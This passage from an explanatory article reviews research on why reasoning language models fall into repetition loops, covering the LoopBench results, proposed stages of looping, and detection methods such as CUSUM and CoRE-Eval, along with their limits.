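Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called LoopBench to study these loops. It has 700 problems written by GPT-5, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which approaches a root by repeated correction. The other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning, and logic puzzles about who knows what. The prompt includes an instruction to show every step.

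The table gives the share of problems on which some of the models looped. In a numerical loop the model repeats a block of digits, and in a statement loop it repeats whole sentences.

| Model (2024 and 2025) | Type | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0% | 17.9% |
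| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | Commercial | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking on | Commercial | 4.9% | 18.6% |

Numerical loops affected every type of model. Statement loops occurred mostly in open reasoning models, at rates of 4% to 45%, compared with at most 3% in base and instruction-tuned models. Training on long reasoning seems to matter, because the distilled 14B model produced more statement loops than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is the same size and from the same family. In commercial models, the rate was at most 1.3% in ten of the twelve settings tested, and the other two settings were both MiMo-V2-Flash. But all six commercial models produced more statement loops with thinking on than with it off, although four of them produced fewer loops overall with thinking on.

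The 44.9% figure also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The same 7B model produced statement loops on 61% of problems at a temperature of 0.1, but on only 4% at 1.0. Its numerical loops fell less, from 31% to 15%.

Some numerical loops may not be faults. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer is 9,999 followed by a decimal point and 700 zeros. The benchmark's limit is 500 repeated tokens, so this answer would count as a loop if the model writes one digit per token.

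### From an impasse to a loop

In one of the truth-teller puzzles, twelve people make statements about one another, and Qwen3-32B had to work out who was lying. It found two consistent solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four, and both are correct. But the model assumed that such puzzles have only one solution, so it concluded that it had made a mistake and checked again. It repeatedly found the same two solutions and drew the same conclusion.

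Duan and colleagues propose that statement loops develop in five stages:

1. The model reaches an impasse. It can't find a solution that satisfies it, but it doesn't stop.
2. It writes a burst of sentences that open with words such as "But" and "Wait".
3. The sentences start to repeat in meaning, while the wording still varies.
4. The wording repeats too.
5. The repetition sustains itself. A model's attention mechanism determines how heavily it weighs each earlier token when choosing the next one, and it weighs recent tokens heavily. Once the recent text consists of repeats, it makes another repeat more likely.

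The researchers studied these stages mainly in two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. Their measurements are better evidence for the order of events than for the causes.

| Stage | What they measured | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse | Looping transcripts in which the model wrote that it was stuck | The impasse starts the loop |
| "But" and "Wait" | More of these words, and more attention to them, just before repetition than in solutions without loops | The words unbalance the model's attention and drive the loop |
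| Repeated meaning | Internal states, sorted into 200 groups, recur in a cycle before the wording does | The model is already trapped |
| Repeated wording | The choice of next token becomes almost certain, and internal states barely change between cycles | Looping is a distinct state, unlike normal reasoning |
| Persistence | Attention to recent text rises as it fills with repeats | Attention makes the loop nearly inescapable |

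A hard problem could cause both the expressions of doubt and the loop, without one leading to the other. Duan and colleagues didn't test whether blocking words such as "Wait" makes loops rarer. Attention to recent text can't be the whole cause, because the same attention pattern appears in normal writing.

### Does re-checking cause the loop?

Experimental evidence suggests that an impasse makes models re-check more. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from 582 word problems, which made them unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew from about 1,200 tokens to 3,200. It used "wait" 14.4 times per response, up from 3.5, and "but" 49.4 times, up from 7.3.

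The model flagged the problem as possibly unsolvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average by the second step. But it concluded that information was missing in only 16.5%. Its first check had found the missing premise, and later checks mostly led it to abandon that finding. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained to reason at length, reported the missing information in 46.9% of its responses.

It is harder to establish whether re-checking then causes loops. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes 200 prompts that require a model to draft an interpretation of a story, correct it, expand it and start again. (Its benchmark is also called LoopBench but is a different one.) These prompts reliably produce loops when the model always picks the most probable token. But they ask for an endless cycle, so some of the repetition is the model following instructions.

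A competing explanation is that models loop because they learned imperfectly. A student model that had learned perfectly to imitate its teacher's reasoning would loop as rarely as the teacher. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the student OpenThinker3-1.5B with its larger teacher, QwQ-32B, on AIME problems. When each model always picked the most probable token, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%.

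The effect also appears in a small artificial task. A path leads from a start point to a junction with five exits, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, a walker at the junction takes the correct exit with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. If a model can't tell the exits apart, it divides the 0.7 among them, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start still has probability 0.3, so it is the most probable move. A model that always picks the most probable move therefore keeps going back, even though the walker in the training examples usually went forward. The trained model reached the goal in only 5.5% of trials, whereas guessing an exit at random would have succeeded in 20%.

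In a real chain of thought, a model can always restate a known fact, and this is easier to learn than finding the next useful step. On this account, the model falls back on re-checking when it is already stuck, so re-checking doesn't cause the impasse.

Pipis and colleagues also took a solution in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck, cut it off just before the final loop, and had both models continue from there. The student looped in all five attempts, and the teacher in none. This was only one problem, but it counts against the idea that the preceding text alone causes the loop. The two accounts are still compatible, since Pipis and colleagues also found that a model becomes more confident in a repetition the longer it continues.

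Another example combines a loop with a circular check. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. This would make the last digit 0, which isn't allowed. The model noticed the contradiction, derived the 18 correctly again and repeated the mistake with the last digit. It did this about five more times, re-checking the sum of 18 but reusing the mistaken step each time.

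Such returns are common in small models. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems by two distilled DeepSeek models. When the models always picked the most probable token, the 1.5B model repeatedly resumed from a point it had already found to be wrong in 83% of its failed attempts, and the 7B model did so in 52%. With random sampling, the figures were 48% and 38%.

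A model can also keep re-checking after it stops repeating the same words. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 models that looped while listing facts. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model gave "Volans" for each of the last 41. The researchers edited a small part of each model's weights, then tested the models on prompts that hadn't guided the choice of edits. The number of loops in 384 responses fell from 46 to 12. But when the two larger models were allowed to write longer responses, their remaining failures shifted towards what the researchers call doom looping, in which a model spends thousands of tokens revisiting a fact that it can't recall and that the edits couldn't supply.

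### A warning before the words repeat

If meaning repeats before wording does, a program might detect a loop early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a model's internal states during statement loops from its states during normal reasoning. The classifier gives each new sentence a score, x, which is higher when the state looks more like a loop. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, then keeps a running total, S:

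new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − r)

r is the average score in normal reasoning. Scores above r raise the total and scores below r lower it, so a single odd sentence has little effect. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

Suppose r is 1, the threshold is 1.5 and the alarm requires two sentences in a row over the threshold. Scores of 1.5, 0.5, 2, 2 and 2 give totals of 0.5, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The low second score brings the total back to 0, and the alarm sounds at the fifth sentence because the fourth and fifth totals are both above 1.5.

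Across eight reasoning models, the method caught 64 to 76% of statement loops before the wording repeated, typically about 40 to 50 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal solutions. Without requiring several sentences in a row, it caught 72 to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40 and 62%.

This false alarm rate is a serious limitation if loops are rarer than in the test sets, which had about as many loops as normal solutions. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 solutions loop. At the average rates, the method would catch about 37 of them but also flag about 275 normal solutions, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

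The rate is also surprisingly high given that the researchers set the threshold above the highest total in a sample of 50 normal solutions. If the test solutions were similar, only about 2% should exceed even that highest total. The threshold evidently didn't carry over well to new problems.

When the system detects a loop, it inserts an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." With early detection, 66 to 88% of looping solutions then reached the end of their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, 2 to 8 percentage points more than when the system waited for the wording to repeat. An inserted instruction can therefore often end a supposedly inescapable loop. However, Duan and colleagues measured only whether the model finished, not whether its answer was right.

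### Finding cycles without labelled examples

*CoRE* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoRE-Eval, a system that detects loops without needing examples of them. It measures how far the model's internal state moves from each step to the next, giving extra weight to changes of direction. If the model repeats a cycle of four steps, these movements repeat every four steps. The system compares the last 32 movements with copies of the same sequence shifted by one to eight steps. When one shift gives a strong match for eight steps in a row, the system ends the reasoning and prompts the model for a final answer.

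In one case, the model had to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i. It treated the 6 as an exponent and kept recalculating (1 + 2i)⁶ until it ran out of space. When CoRE-Eval stopped the recalculation, the model gave the right answer, 6 + 9i.

Li and colleagues tested three distilled DeepSeek models on three sets of mathematics problems. CoRE-Eval shortened the reasoning by 14 to 36%, and accuracy changed by −1.5 to +10 points, with an average gain of about 2.4. The 10-point gain came from the 32B model on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the model solved three more. The models always picked the most probable token, which makes loops more common, and a model that ran out of space scored nothing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models reaching an answer before they ran out of space.

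| | CUSUM | CoRE-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | How much each sentence's internal state resembles a loop | Whether changes in the internal state recur in a cycle |
| Labelled loops needed | Yes | No |
| When it acts | Usually before the wording repeats | After a cycle has persisted for several steps |
| Loops caught and false alarms | 64–76% and 24–34% | Not reported |
| Effect on right answers | Not reported | −1.5 to +10 points |

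The two studies measured different things, so their results can't show which method is better. Both methods need access to a model's internal states, so outside users can't apply them to closed commercial models.

### Ending a loop doesn't repair the argument

Another of Li and colleagues' examples shows that stopping a loop doesn't ensure sound reasoning. A geometry problem asks for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle, given two ways of packing smaller circles along one side. The model's equations implied that 544 = 4,048, and it looped while trying to fix them until CoRE-Eval stopped it. The model then claimed that 272/2,024 equals 192/5, although the first number is about 0.13 and the second is 38.4. From this it obtained the correct answer, 197, which it may have remembered from training. This counts as a success in the experiment, even though the argument is invalid.

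Re-checking can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In a Tower of Hanoi problem from LoopBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had to move 18 disks, with a fixed limit on the number of moves for each. The limits allow 6,764 moves in total, but the puzzle needs at least 262,143. The model repeatedly wrote that the task might be impossible, which was correct, and then questioned this because the instructions were to move the disks. If instructed to conclude, it could report that the task is impossible or invent a solution. Counting finished responses does not distinguish between these outcomes.

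Neither detector examines premises, so neither would likely notice the flaw in the isosceles proof. The proof moves steadily forward and stops after five lines, which is too few steps to fill CoRE-Eval's window.

A loop alarm could still be a useful reason to check the premises. In the truth-teller puzzle, the model needed to recheck its assumption that there was only one solution, and in the digit problem, how it had treated the last digit. The system could prompt the model to identify the assumption all its failed attempts shared, instead of telling it to conclude. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried this, and a model might not identify an assumption it holds firmly.
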